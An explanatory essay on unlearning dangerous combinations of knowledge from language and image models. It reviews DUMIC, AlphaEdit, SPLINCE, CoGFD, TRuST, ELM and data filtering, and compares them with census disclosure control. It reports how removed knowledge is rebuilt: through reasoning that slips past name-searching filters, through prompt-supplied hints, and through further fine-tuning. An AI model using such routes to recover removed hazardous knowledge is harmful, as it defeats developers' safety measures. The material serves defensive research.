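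*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on small models trained from scratch. To answer "Where was the director of this film born?", a model must first identify the director and then look up the birthplace. The lower layers of these models did the first step correctly. The upper layers could do the second only if training had included other questions that used the same birthplace as a second step. If the birthplace had appeared in training only as a separate fact, the upper layers had learned only to pass on an answer that the lower layers had already found. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that information went through the same layers twice, the models could join these facts too, so a developer can't count on this weakness lasting.

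A model's ability to combine facts also depends on its size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question without written reasoning, even with all the facts in the prompt. Much larger models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models already knew all the facts and had to answer immediately.

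| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. For Gemini and Opus, the prompts added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more room to compute. Without the numbers, Gemini answered 46 percent of two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it. Still, the improvement since GPT-4 is large. These questions also resemble the developer's problem more closely than questions about invented facts do, because the supporting facts in a real model mostly come from its original training.

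Models that write out their reasoning can rebuild a target even after unlearning. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) made a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, unlearn facts about Elon Musk. They then described Musk without naming him and asked the model which of several other facts was about the same person. For example, it had to match a description involving the Hyperloop with Neuralink. They used only questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. After unlearning with NPO, it still got 65 percent right, and it wrote Musk's name in its reasoning 92 percent of the time.

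Mentioning the person's name while reasoning helped the model answer. In a separate check on 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly, Maharjan and Liu told the model not to mention the name, and its accuracy fell to 63 percent. With little-known people, the unlearned model never wrote the name but still answered 60 to 90 percent of the questions correctly, so a filter that searches the reasoning for forbidden names would miss all of these cases.

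### Searching for paths and cutting them

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues introduced Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), a method for choosing which supporting facts to remove. It treats people and things as points in a network and facts as links between them. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, a path from Ron to Ginny might run through their father, Arthur. The method has four steps.

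1. **Search.** The program asks the model for facts about Ron and collects the names in its answer. It adds names from the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, because the model may associate Ron with people it didn't mention. For each name, it asks the model how that person is related to Ron, and then continues from there until it reaches Ginny or a limit on the number of links.
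2. **Verify.** A language model checks whether the facts on each path, taken alone, support the target. A path through Ron's friend Harry, who marries Ginny, connects the two but does not suggest that they are siblings, so the program discards it.
3. **Weight.** The program turns each remaining fact into a multiple-choice question. It keeps the fact only if the model answers correctly and with enough confidence, and that confidence becomes the cost of removing it. The researchers first correct the model's probabilities, since models are often surer than they should be.
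4. **Cut.** The program finds the minimum cut, the cheapest set of links whose removal breaks every path from Ron to Ginny. The developer adds these facts to the forget set, along with the target, and runs an ordinary unlearning method.

Suppose the search finds two paths, with these invented confidences:

- Ron's father is Arthur (0.9), and Arthur's daughter is Ginny (0.6).
- Ron's mother is Molly (0.7), and Molly's daughter is Ginny (0.8).

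Breaking each path at its weaker link means removing Arthur–Ginny and Ron–Molly, for a total cost of 1.3. No other cut is cheaper.

Suppose the model also weakly encodes that Arthur and Molly are married (0.3). This adds a path from Ron to Arthur to Molly to Ginny, and the earlier cut of 1.3 removes none of its three links. Someone who knows that Ron's father is married to Ginny's mother will guess that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

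| Links to remove | Cost if the search misses the marriage | Cost if the search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur–Ginny, Ron–Molly | **1.3** | 1.6, because the marriage must go too |
| Arthur–Ginny, Molly–Ginny | 1.4 | **1.4** |
| Ron–Arthur, Ron–Molly | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ron–Arthur, Molly–Ginny | 1.7 | 2.0, because the marriage must go too |

The best choice is now to remove both of Ginny's links, at a cost of 1.4. The developer who missed the marriage saved 0.1 but left the target recoverable. The third step might also discard the marriage because the model is unsure of it, which would be a mistake if users can easily look it up.

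A target fact is exposed if its link would complete a loop with retained facts, whereas in the network for tables, a hidden cell is safe from exact disclosure if its link lies on a loop of hidden cells. The developer's calculation is much easier than the agency's, because a computer can find a minimum cut quickly even in a large network but may be unable to find the best pattern of hidden cells. However, the developer has to discover the network by asking questions, while the agency starts with a complete one.

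### What the cut achieves

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They built a reference network of 4,122 facts from the Harry Potter novels. For each model, they chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths.

The researchers score forgetting on each supporting path in the reference network. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in confidence in its weakest fact, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.2 scores 0.75. They average the scores over the paths for each target and then over the targets. To measure damage, they check how often the model's answers to questions about nearby facts stay the same. The table gives the results for a version of NPO that also trains on a retain set.

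| What the forget set contains | Gemma: facts | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby knowledge | Qwen: facts | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |

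On Qwen, the cut gets most of the benefit of removing all supporting facts, with much less collateral damage. On Gemma, the cut is a compromise that leaves much of the target's support intact. Removing all supporting facts from Gemma is hardly practical, because the model then changes its answers to four out of five nearby questions. With plain gradient ascent, removing them all reduced both nearby knowledge and reasoning on Gemma to zero.

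Part of the improvement comes from training on more examples. The forget set with the cut is more than twice as large as the one with only the targets, so Wang and colleagues also ran targets-only unlearning on Qwen with 236 examples. For the method in the table, this raised the forgetting score from 0.555 to 0.716, about halfway to the cut's 0.883. Across the five methods tested, the extra examples account for a third to three quarters of the gain. The cut still scored higher on forgetting with every method, but it also damaged nearby knowledge more than the enlarged targets-only set did.

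The scores average over paths, so a score can be high while a target remains exposed, because a user needs only one intact path to rebuild it. Qwen's targets had about 32 paths each in the reference network. If each path were either broken or intact, a score of 0.9 would leave about three intact per target. A statistical agency would never average a cell's protection over the different ways of calculating its value.

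The nearby-knowledge score also excludes the supporting facts. On Gemma, the forget set with the cut contains 132 harmless facts, and the score doesn't count their loss as damage. This is like judging a census suppression pattern only by the cells that are still published.

Forgetting became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the five methods' average score fell from 0.99 for the 50 targets with the most paths to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. One method's score fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search finds a smaller share of the paths for the additional targets. A list of dangerous combinations with all their variants could easily have more than 200 entries.

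### Paths outside the network

The cut breaks every path in the network that the search has built, so its protection depends on how complete that network is. On Gemma, the search kept 1,376 paths after verification, while the reference network contained 2,794 that Gemma's knowledge supported. The search found no path for 7 of the 100 targets, although the reference network had at least one for each. Without the Jacobian lens, it would have missed 24 targets. On Qwen, the search missed 4 with the lens and 9 without it. Repeating the search would find more paths but take more computing time. One search takes 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma.

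Even the reference network is only a better list, because other language models extracted it from seven novels and a real model is trained on far more text. A statistical agency can use its table's equations to prove the limits of a hidden value. A developer has no such equations, so it can show that a search found no more paths to the target but can't prove that none remain.

Some inferences do not form a path. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six forms of reasoning on three models. One is the chain, in which each fact begins where the previous one ends. Another is elimination. If one of three sisters plays the cello, and it is neither Ann nor Beth, it must be Clara. A search for chains would miss "Ann does not play the cello" because that fact is not a link on any path from Clara to the cello.

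Unlearning reduced accuracy much more on some forms of question than on others. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent removed 83 percent of the model's original accuracy on chain questions but only 33 percent on elimination questions. A different method removed 64 percent on chains and 28 percent on questions that reason backward from a false consequence ("if it were ripe it would be red; it isn't red"). After unlearning with some methods, the model did better on certain forms than before. Language models wrote and checked the questions, so some of this variation may be noise. But the forms on which unlearning works poorly differ so much between methods that a developer who tests only chains will probably overestimate what any of them has removed.

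A separate problem is that DUMIC uses the model's confidence in a fact to measure how much losing it would matter, so it tends to remove the facts with the lowest confidence. Confidence is a doubtful measure of a fact's value. For example, a model may have high confidence in a minor character's hair color and fairly low confidence in the right dose of an uncommon medicine, in which case DUMIC would remove the dose first.

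Developers could set the costs themselves, as agencies do. In the Weasley example, suppose the developer values the link between Molly and Ginny at twice its confidence. The cost of removing both of Ginny's links then rises from 1.4 to 2.2, which is more than the 1.6 for removing both of Ron's. Setting costs by hand for thousands of facts would be slow, but a developer could estimate them from how often users need each fact and how easily they can find it elsewhere.

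For dangerous combinations, the penalty for removing each fact also has to reflect what the developer has promised to keep. The supporting facts may include the harmless parts themselves, which the developer is trying to preserve by removing only the combination. The developer can set a very high penalty for removing these facts, so that the program cuts others where possible. But if the developer must keep every fact on a path, no acceptable cut exists. In the earlier tiger example, every feature that describes the animal also belongs to a cat or a zebra that the model has to know. In such cases, the developer has to give up some of the parts or accept that users can still put the combination together.

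## Removing a combination from the weights while keeping its parts

After choosing what to remove, a developer changes the weights so that the model loses the combination but keeps its parts. In a table, this corresponds to changing the inner cells without changing any total. Here is the worked table with the cell containing the sensitive 9 emptied this way.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Total |
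|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 30 → 21 | 12 | 18 → 27 | 60 |
| Row 2 | 6 → 15 | 25 | **9 → 0** | 40 |
| Row 3 | 24 | 13 | 33 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 60 | 170 |

Nine steps around the loop from the graph test reduce the 9 to 0, and each step changes four cells by 1. The set of all changes that keep the totals the same is called the null space of the totals. In this table, every such change is a mixture of moves around the four rectangles that have the 9 at one corner. Any such change that alters the 9 also alters at least three other cells.

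Unlike a statistical agency, a developer can't leave a cell blank, so unlearning is more like the table above, where the totals are still right but three harmless cells are wrong.

### Edits that leave retained outputs unchanged

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the weights of a language model. It treats certain layers as a store of facts. Each of these layers receives a list of numbers, called a key, that represents something like "the latest Olympic Games were held in". The layer multiplies the key *k* by a grid of weights *W* to produce a value, *v* = *Wk*, that represents "Paris".

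To change a fact, the developer adds a correction Δ to *W*. Let *K*₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of the facts to keep. If Δ*K*₀ = 0, then

(*W* + Δ)*K*₀ = *WK*₀,

and the layer gives the same output as before for every one of those keys. To find corrections with this property, the method computes the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, which are directions, each with a number showing how heavily the retained keys use it. It keeps only the directions that the retained keys hardly use, places them side by side in a matrix *Û*, and forms the projection

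*P* = *ÛÛ*ᵀ.

Multiplying any correction by *P* strips out everything that would affect the retained keys. The method then looks for the correction of this kind that best produces the new facts:

Δ*P* = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹.

Here *K*₁ holds the keys of the facts to change, *R* is the difference between the outputs the developer wants for those facts and the current outputs, *K*ₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and *I* is the identity matrix.

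Fang and colleagues edit single facts, but their method could also be applied to a combination. An invented layer with three inputs, one output and weights (2, 3, 4) shows how. The key for children is (1, 0, 0), which gives 2, and the key for wine is (0, 1, 0), which gives 3. The third input is active only when both appear, so the key for children with wine is (1, 1, 1), which gives 9. Neither of the two retained keys uses the third input, so changing its weight from 4 to −5 lowers the combination's output to 0 and leaves the outputs for children and wine at 2 and 3.

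Now suppose the key for the combination is (1, 1, 0), the sum of the keys for children and wine. Its output is 5, and no edit that preserves the outputs for children and wine can change it. A null-space edit can change only what the combination adds to its parts, which resembles the correction *q* in the log-linear model of a table.

The guarantee covers only the keys in *K*₀, which in practice come from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. Even these facts can shift a little, because their keys have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so the method treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero.

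Editing can change other facts a lot. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and 98.9 percent of them took effect, but the score for leaving neighboring facts alone fell from 89.5 percent to 67.9. The best competing method scored 61.4, so the projection helps but still leaves many neighboring facts unprotected.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and then kept editing. On the same Llama model, the share of successful edits was 99 percent after 2,000 edits and 49 percent after 5,000. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. They suspect that the edits use up the free directions.

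The method also failed on two newer model families. In one, Gemma 2, a later step rescales the layer's output, which probably breaks the method's assumption that a correction passes through unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text, though they could not rule out a fault in the published code.

### Removing one label and protecting another

The null-space method protects a list of inputs. A developer can instead protect a general property, such as whether a text is about wine. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes a method for this, now known as SPLINCE, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs.

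Let *x* be the list of numbers inside the model for a given input, *z* a label for the concept to remove, and *y* a label for the one to keep. Σₓz is the covariance of *x* and *z*, which records how the numbers in *x* rise and fall with *z*, and Σₓy is the same for *y*. SPLINCE replaces *x* with *Px*, where *P* has to meet two conditions:

*P*Σₓz = 0 and *P*Σₓy = Σₓy.

Under the first condition, no linear classifier (one that adds up the numbers with fixed weights) can use *Px* to predict *z*. The second condition keeps the covariance with *y* unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the size of this covariance would be a weaker requirement. Of the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes *x* the least on average. An earlier method, LEACE, imposes only the first condition.

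Holstege and colleagues tested this on sentences about people's jobs that a language model had to continue with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the idea that plumbers are men, and keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in a job's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6. After SPLINCE, the multiplier was 0.8, where 1 would mean no effect. The multiplier for factual gender went from 15.7 to 24.3 with SPLINCE and to 12.1 with LEACE. In Llama 3 8B, that multiplier went from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE.

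SPLINCE therefore protected the facts better than LEACE, but even with the covariance fixed, the model's use of them rose by half in one case and fell by almost a third in the other. SPLINCE also guarantees removal only against linear classifiers, and the rest of a model is not linear. Holstege and colleagues add that the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. Because it leaves the weights unchanged, someone who has downloaded the model could skip the extra step.

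To apply SPLINCE to a combination, a developer could use *z* to mark texts in which children and wine appear together and *y* to mark each of them separately. The proof assumes that the directions to remove and the directions to keep do not overlap. If the model represents the combination only as the sum of its parts, those directions overlap, and no *P* can meet both conditions. The three-input layer has the same obstacle.

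### Erasing a combination from an image model

Nie and colleagues, who defined this problem and gave the wine example above, built a method, CoGFD, to solve it. CoGFD lists the combinations that share the theme, then trains the model to stop drawing them.

To make the list, CoGFD uses two copies of GPT-4. One generates a graph of related phrases and the other checks it for mistakes. The graph has three kinds of links. Conjunction links connect "kids drink wine" to its parts, which are kid, drink and wine. Equivalence links connect it to phrases with the same meaning, such as "children consume wine", and inclusion links connect it to narrower cases, such as "minor imbibes wine". In one run, the first copy listed "youth drinks beverage" as a case of underage drinking, and the second had it changed to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". The program then repeats the process with one of the new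 combinations, so the graph grows from a single phrase.

The training step makes use of how these image models work. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, here numbered from 1,000 down to 0. At each step, the model predicts which part of the current picture is noise. CoGFD compares the predictions of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original. For a prompt *p*, the distance *D*(*p*) is the sum of the squared differences between the two over a chosen range of steps. For a combination *m* with parts *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, the training minimizes

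*L* = α · exp(−*D*(*m*)) + (1 − α) · exp(*D*(*c*₁) + … + *D*(*c*ₖ)).

The first term shrinks as the model's response to the joint prompt moves away from the original, and the second grows if the response to any of the parts moves. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1, which puts most of the weight on the parts. Before training, every distance is 0 and *L* is 1. Forgetting the combination completely lowers the first term only from 0.1 to 0, so once the distances for the parts add up to more than about 0.105, *L* is above 1, which is worse than before training. Plain gradient ascent has no such limit, which is one reason it does so much damage.

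CoGFD compares the predictions only in the early steps, 1,000 to 750, because a diffusion model forms the large shapes of a picture first and the fine detail later. The large shapes determine whether a picture shows a child holding a glass. The table below shows results for variations of the method. The scores measure how well pictures match their prompts, so a good result is low in the first column and high in the second.

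| Version | Erased combination | Individual concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| Full CoGFD | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| No conjunction links | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| No equivalence links | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| No inclusion links | 24.6 | 27.9 |
| Trained on steps 750 to 500 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| Trained on steps 250 to 0 | 31.0 | 30.2 |

Without the conjunction links, CoGFD cannot identify which parts to protect, and the individual concepts are damaged most. Training on the early steps removes far more of the combination than training on the last steps, which barely affects it. The damage to the individual concepts is about the same whichever steps are used. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain, since the score for the combination without inclusion links varied by 3.6 points either way.

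To test whether the removal extends to new phrasings, Nie and colleagues collected 100 harmful combinations for each of ten themes. They gave each method one combination per theme, generated pictures from the other 99, and had people check the results. CoGFD left fewer inappropriate pictures than five other erasure methods on all ten themes. However, ChatGPT wrote the test phrases and GPT-4 wrote the graph, so the graph may match the test phrases better than it would match what real users write.

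Nie and colleagues ran another test laid out like a table, with 20 objects as rows and 50 painting styles as columns. They erased 100 combinations, such as a cat in sketch style, and checked whether a classifier could still recognize the object and the style in pictures of other combinations. The original model scored 98.8 percent throughout.

| Method | Object: erased object, other styles | Object: nothing shared | Style: erased style, other objects | Style: nothing shared |
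|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 97.5 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 91.4 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| CA | 80.9 | 86.3 | 71.8 | 87.5 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 96.1 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 80.2 | 41.1 | 83.0 |

After ESD removed one kind of cat picture, the classifier recognized fewer than half of the objects, such as cats in other styles. SalUn kept the objects but lost most of the style, which in census terms is hiding a cell by destroying its column. CoGFD did best on every measure. Its loss on objects was nearly the same whether or not a picture shared anything with the erased combination, which suggests slight damage across the model. Its loss on styles was concentrated in the erased style.

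Nie and colleagues set a rather odd standard for success in this test, training each model until the classifier found neither the object nor the style in pictures of the erased combination. A model that responded to "a cat in sketch style" with a cat in oils would have failed, even though it had removed the combination.

### Changing fewer weights

CoGFD adjusts all the weights in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. TRuST, the method Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) present in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, changes only a few of them. It generates a picture from the unwanted prompt, scores how well the two match, and calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the score. It adjusts only the weights whose effect is more than two standard deviations above the average, then selects again. Earlier methods such as SalUn selected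 weights once at the start, but Mansi and colleagues found that the relevant set changes after every step.

The version recommended for combinations makes the model's noise prediction less sensitive to the selected weights. A second term penalizes errors on photographs of everyday things. Without this term, a model that had unlearned dogs also got worse at drawing cats.

TRuST took 60 training steps and 15 minutes to remove a combination, while CoGFD took 150 steps and 30 minutes. The score for how well pictures matched the erased prompt fell from 31.3 to 19.3, while the score for other prompts fell only from 31.3 to 30.4. When Mansi and colleagues removed four combinations, including a boy holding a gun and a drunk person driving, the scores were 21.1 for the erased prompts and 30.7 for other prompts. In their comparison, TRuST also preserved the individual concepts better than CoGFD.

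TRuST has no graph of equivalent phrases, and the photographs in its second term cover 80 everyday concepts instead of the specific parts of the combination. A developer could add such a graph and photographs of those parts. CoGFD's list of variants and TRuST's choice of weights solve different problems, so a developer could use both.

Mansi and colleagues also tried switching off the weights they had identified. Switching off 23 weights removed Van Gogh's style but also made unrelated pictures worse. The model still drew dogs after they switched off the 14 weights for "dog". If even a single concept has no separate set of weights, a combination is unlikely to have one.

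### Language models

The best-known unlearning methods for language models remove subjects or facts. RMU, released in 2024 with the WMDP test questions, removes subjects. Its training pushes the model's internal activity toward a fixed random pattern on texts from the forget set and keeps it close to the original model's activity on retained texts. Because the pattern is random, the model's answers about the removed subject can turn into gibberish.

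Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, give the model a clearer target. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), relies on the model's own sense of how an expert and a beginner would write. Let *c*₋ be an introduction such as "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" and *c*₊ one such as "This text is written by a novice with no knowledge of bioweapons". For a text *X*, the new model should assign a probability proportional to

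*P*(*X*) · (*P*(*X* | *c*₊) / *P*(*X* | *c*₋))^η,

where *P* is the original model and η sets the strength of the removal.

Suppose the original model chooses between a precise technical term (0.6) and a vague phrase (0.4). After the specialist's introduction the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice's they are 0.2 and 0.8. With η at 1, the term gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the phrase gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.09 and 0.91, so the model will usually choose the vague phrase. Words that both writers would use equally often keep their relative probabilities.

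ELM adds a small set of weights to the early layers and trains them to reproduce these probabilities, while also training on retained texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25, and on a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model | Version | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 64.4 | 58.5 |
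| | RMU | 30.5 | 57.5 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 63.7 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 56.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Original | 82.7 | 80.8 |
| | ELM | 33.1 | 78.4 |

On Zephyr, the two methods do about equally well on these scores, but ELM's text on the removed subject is much more fluent. On Llama, ELM removes more of the subject and does less damage to other knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues left out the training on retained texts, Zephyr's general-knowledge score fell to 23.6 percent, which is no better than guessing.

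Both methods also reduced accuracy on harmless subjects close to the removed one, and Gandikota and colleagues say deeply interconnected concepts are ELM's most significant difficulty. Removing a combination is the extreme case, because the subjects closest to it are its own parts.

A developer could still adapt these methods to combinations. CoGFD's main idea is easy to adapt. The forget set would contain passages that join the parts, and the retain set would contain passages about each part alone. ConceptGuard's pairs of harmful and benign uses are roughly this kind of data. With ELM, the developer could also rewrite the two introductions. In a harmless trial with baking soda and vinegar, the first would describe a writer who knows that they fizz when mixed. The second would describe a writer who knows all about baking and salad dressing but has never seen baking soda and vinegar together.

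The second writer is the weak point because a model has read many novices, and so can imitate one, but few people write as experts with one precise gap. The model may also work out the answer from the chemistry it is supposed to keep. In that case, *c*₊ and *c*₋ lead to the same text and ELM has nothing to train toward. A developer could check for this with little compute before any training by asking the original model to answer in both roles.

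### Leaving the material out of training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can try to keep it from learning the material at all, which is already common in biology. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2, a genome model, was trained on data that leave out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

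In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights. A program searched every training document for a list of terms related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter discarded any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main phase of training. A milder version, used for the last phase, had a small classifier review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

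The filtered models did poorly on WMDP's biology questions and showed no loss on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what models protected after training could withstand.

Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text and misses stray sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English pages. They filter individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

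The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With medical tokens hidden, the largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole documents filtered out, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is very small.

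Both studies remove a subject. To remove a combination, a developer would have to delete the passages that join the parts and keep the far more numerous passages about each part alone. Token filtering suits this better, because a page about two products may have only one sentence about mixing them. But the classifier would have to recognize the connection between the parts, since the words in that sentence also appear in thousands of harmless ones.

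Even a perfect filter would only take the cell out of the training data and leave its row and column. How much this achieves should depend on how well the parts predict the combination. Filtering out images of children with wine would probably do very little, because an image model can combine the two by itself. A surprising chemical reaction is a better candidate. If no remaining text mentions it, the model has nothing to memorize and would have to work it out.

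Rathi and Radford's results give some reason for optimism, because medicine draws heavily on biology and their models did not rebuild the medical knowledge from the biology they kept. But small models reason poorly, and exam questions mostly test specific facts. The experiments on joining facts also suggest that a large model may fill a gap that remains in a small one trained on the same filtered data.

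The question would be fairly easy to test on harmless material. A researcher could choose some pairs of ingredients with surprising reactions and some with predictable ones, delete every passage that discusses both ingredients of a pair together, and train models of several sizes on the remaining text. If the models still answered questions about the surprising pairs correctly, and larger models did so more often, filtering alone would not be enough.

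Only those who train a model can filter its training data, and adding a combination to the list later means retraining from the start. Filtering also does nothing about information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could readily use dangerous knowledge once someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. A user needs to supply even less for a combination, because the model already has the parts and lacks only the hint that they belong together.

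For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful texts. It made up for some of what filtering missed, including knowledge supplied in the prompt. None of the defenses they tested held when an attacker trained the model further and then supplied the missing information.

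## What to put in place of the removed content

A developer who has removed a combination has to decide how the model should respond when users ask about it. Agencies face the same choice with a sensitive cell. They can leave it blank, publish a false but plausible number, or add random noise to the real one.

### Blanks and false numbers

The agency marks each suppressed cell with a D, so readers know it is withholding a number, and every number that remains is the agency's best estimate. Dulá and colleagues count this openness among the method's advantages. They add that a reader can't tell a sensitive cell from the harmless suppressed cells around it, because all carry the same mark. The main drawback is that a table with many gaps is unsuitable for statistical modeling.

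Controlled tabular adjustment, which Larry Cox and Ramesh Dandekar proposed in 2002, publishes a number in every cell. It moves the sensitive value a safe distance from the truth, then changes other cells as little as possible so that the totals still add up. If the agency doesn't want anyone to know the 9 in the worked table to within 4, it can publish 13 and offset the extra 4 at the other corners of one of the four rectangles.

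| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 30 | 12 → 16 | 18 → 14 | 60 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 25 → 21 | **9 → 13** | 40 |
| Row 3 | 24 | 13 | 33 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 60 | 170 |

The changes add up to 16, the smallest total that would balance the table. The published version leaves out the arrows, so readers see nine numbers with nothing to mark the four that are wrong. The agency has to keep the distance secret, because a reader who knew that it was 4, and that the 13 was the sensitive cell, could conclude that the true value was 9 or 17.

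The optimization is easier than for suppression, because the program makes a two-way choice (up or down) only for the sensitive cells instead of for every cell. In 2004, Dulá and colleagues found the best adjustment for a table of almost 50,000 cells in less than 28 hours. But adjusting a few sensitive cells can change most of a table. In an example from Cox and Dandekar with six sensitive cells, the best solution changed 23 of the 30 published numbers, including five column totals. The program was allowed to change the nonsensitive numbers by up to 10 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, it found no solution.

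An economist studying the whole table may hardly notice the adjustments. In tests on simulated tables, the correlation between the original and adjusted cells was at least 0.9999. But someone who needs one particular number is worse off than if the cell showed a D, because they can't tell whether that number was changed.

### Noise

For many business surveys, the Census Bureau changes each company's data before adding up the table. McKenna and Haubach (2019), in *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*, illustrate the method with changes of about 10 percent (the real figure is confidential). The program multiplies everything a company reported by a random number close to 1.1 or 0.9. A cell with a single company therefore changes by about 10 percent, while in a cell with many companies the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. This puts most of the noise in the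 cells that need protection, and the totals still add up because the program calculates them from the altered data.

For surveys with one especially important table, the Bureau developed balanced noise, which alternates the direction of the noise from one company to the next within each cell of that table. Suppose four companies contribute 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the noise changes each value by 10%. With random directions, all four could go up, raising the total from 100 to 110. Alternating the directions gives 44 + 27 + 22 + 9 = 102.

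Differential privacy gives noise a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that are identical except that one of them also contains a particular person's record. A procedure *M*, which adds noise and publishes the result, is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · *P*(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*),

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. No result can be much more likely with the person's record than without it, so no result can reveal much about whether the record is there. If ε is 0.1, the factor *e*^ε is about 1.105. A reader who considered it a coin toss whether someone was in the data could become at most 52.5 percent sure. If ε is 1, the limit is 73 percent.

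For a single count, the usual way to do this is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a city of 100,000 but makes the count useless for a block of 9 people. The guarantee holds no matter what the reader already knows. Suppression has no such guarantee, and Hawes and colleagues call its risk assessments "brittle" because outside information or collusion can expose the hidden cells.

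The 2020 Census used a closely related definition. The Bureau added noise to counts from the national level down to single blocks, but it kept some figures exact, including the population of each state and the number of housing units in each block. A program then adjusted the noisy counts to be non-negative whole numbers consistent with the exact ones. The guarantee doesn't cover what the exact figures reveal. For example, someone who somehow knew about all but one of a state's residents could tell from the state total whether the census had counted the remaining person.

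An older technique, data swapping, also preserved some totals. McKenna and Haubach explain that the Bureau exchanged the records of similar households in different places, usually within the same county. Both households in a pair had the same number of adults and children. These exchanges changed the figures for towns but not for the county.

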